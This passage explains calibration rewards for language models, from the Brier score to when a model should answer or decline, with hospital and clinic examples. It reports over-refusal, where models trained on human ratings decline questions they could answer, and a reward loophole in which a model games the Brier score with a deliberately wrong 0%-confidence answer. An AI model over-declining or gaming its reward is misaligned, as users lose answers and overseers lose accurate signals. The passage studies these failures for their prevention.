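where q is the stated confidence and y is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. If an answer is right 70% of the time, stating 70% costs 0.21 on average and stating 100% costs 0.30. The average penalty is lowest when the stated confidence equals the true probability. The square matters. With a penalty equal to the plain distance between q and y, stating 70% would cost 0.42 and stating 100% only 0.30, so the model would learn to exaggerate.

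A model scored only by the Brier score could give a deliberately wrong answer with 0% confidence and receive no penalty. Adding a point for a right answer prevents this. If the model states its true probability p of being right, its average reward is then p − p(1 − p), or p², so it does best by giving the answer most likely to be right. Damani and colleagues (*Beyond Binary Rewards*, 2025) trained language models with a reward of this kind and found better calibration with no loss of accuracy.

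Şenol and colleagues summarize three studies of how training affects when models decline to answer. Cheng and colleagues found that 7-billion-parameter models trained to admit ignorance sometimes did better on tests of declining than models ten times larger without that training. Yang and colleagues found that training a model to recognize which questions it can answer reliably can make it both better at declining and more helpful. But Feng and colleagues found that models trained on human ratings often decline questions they could answer and also confidently answer questions they should decline. Making these models more cautious in general would fix only the second problem and make the first worse.

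The tests on Qwen3-VL-8B showed that training for calibration doesn't necessarily teach a model to base its confidence on the evidence. Testers should check a trained model on inputs that lack the evidence, as well as on the kind of questions it trained on.

### The cost of declining too often

In the example with 100 questions, raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.75 prevents nine errors but gives up 21 right answers. If a right answer earns 1 point, the change is worthwhile when the penalty for an error is 3 points, since it saves 27 points and loses 21. When the penalty is 2 points, it saves only 18 and still loses 21.

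So far declining has been worth exactly zero, which is rarely true outside a test. If declining is worth d points, answering pays when

p > (c + d) / (1 + c)

Suppose again that an error loses 3 points. If a hospital sends every declined scan to a radiologist who can settle the question, declining might be worth 0.5 points even after paying for her time, and the confidence threshold for answering rises from 0.75 to 0.875. If a remote clinic has no radiologist and declining only delays treatment, declining might be worth −0.2 points, and the threshold falls to 0.70. A model that is 80% confident about a scan should therefore decline in the hospital but answer in the clinic.
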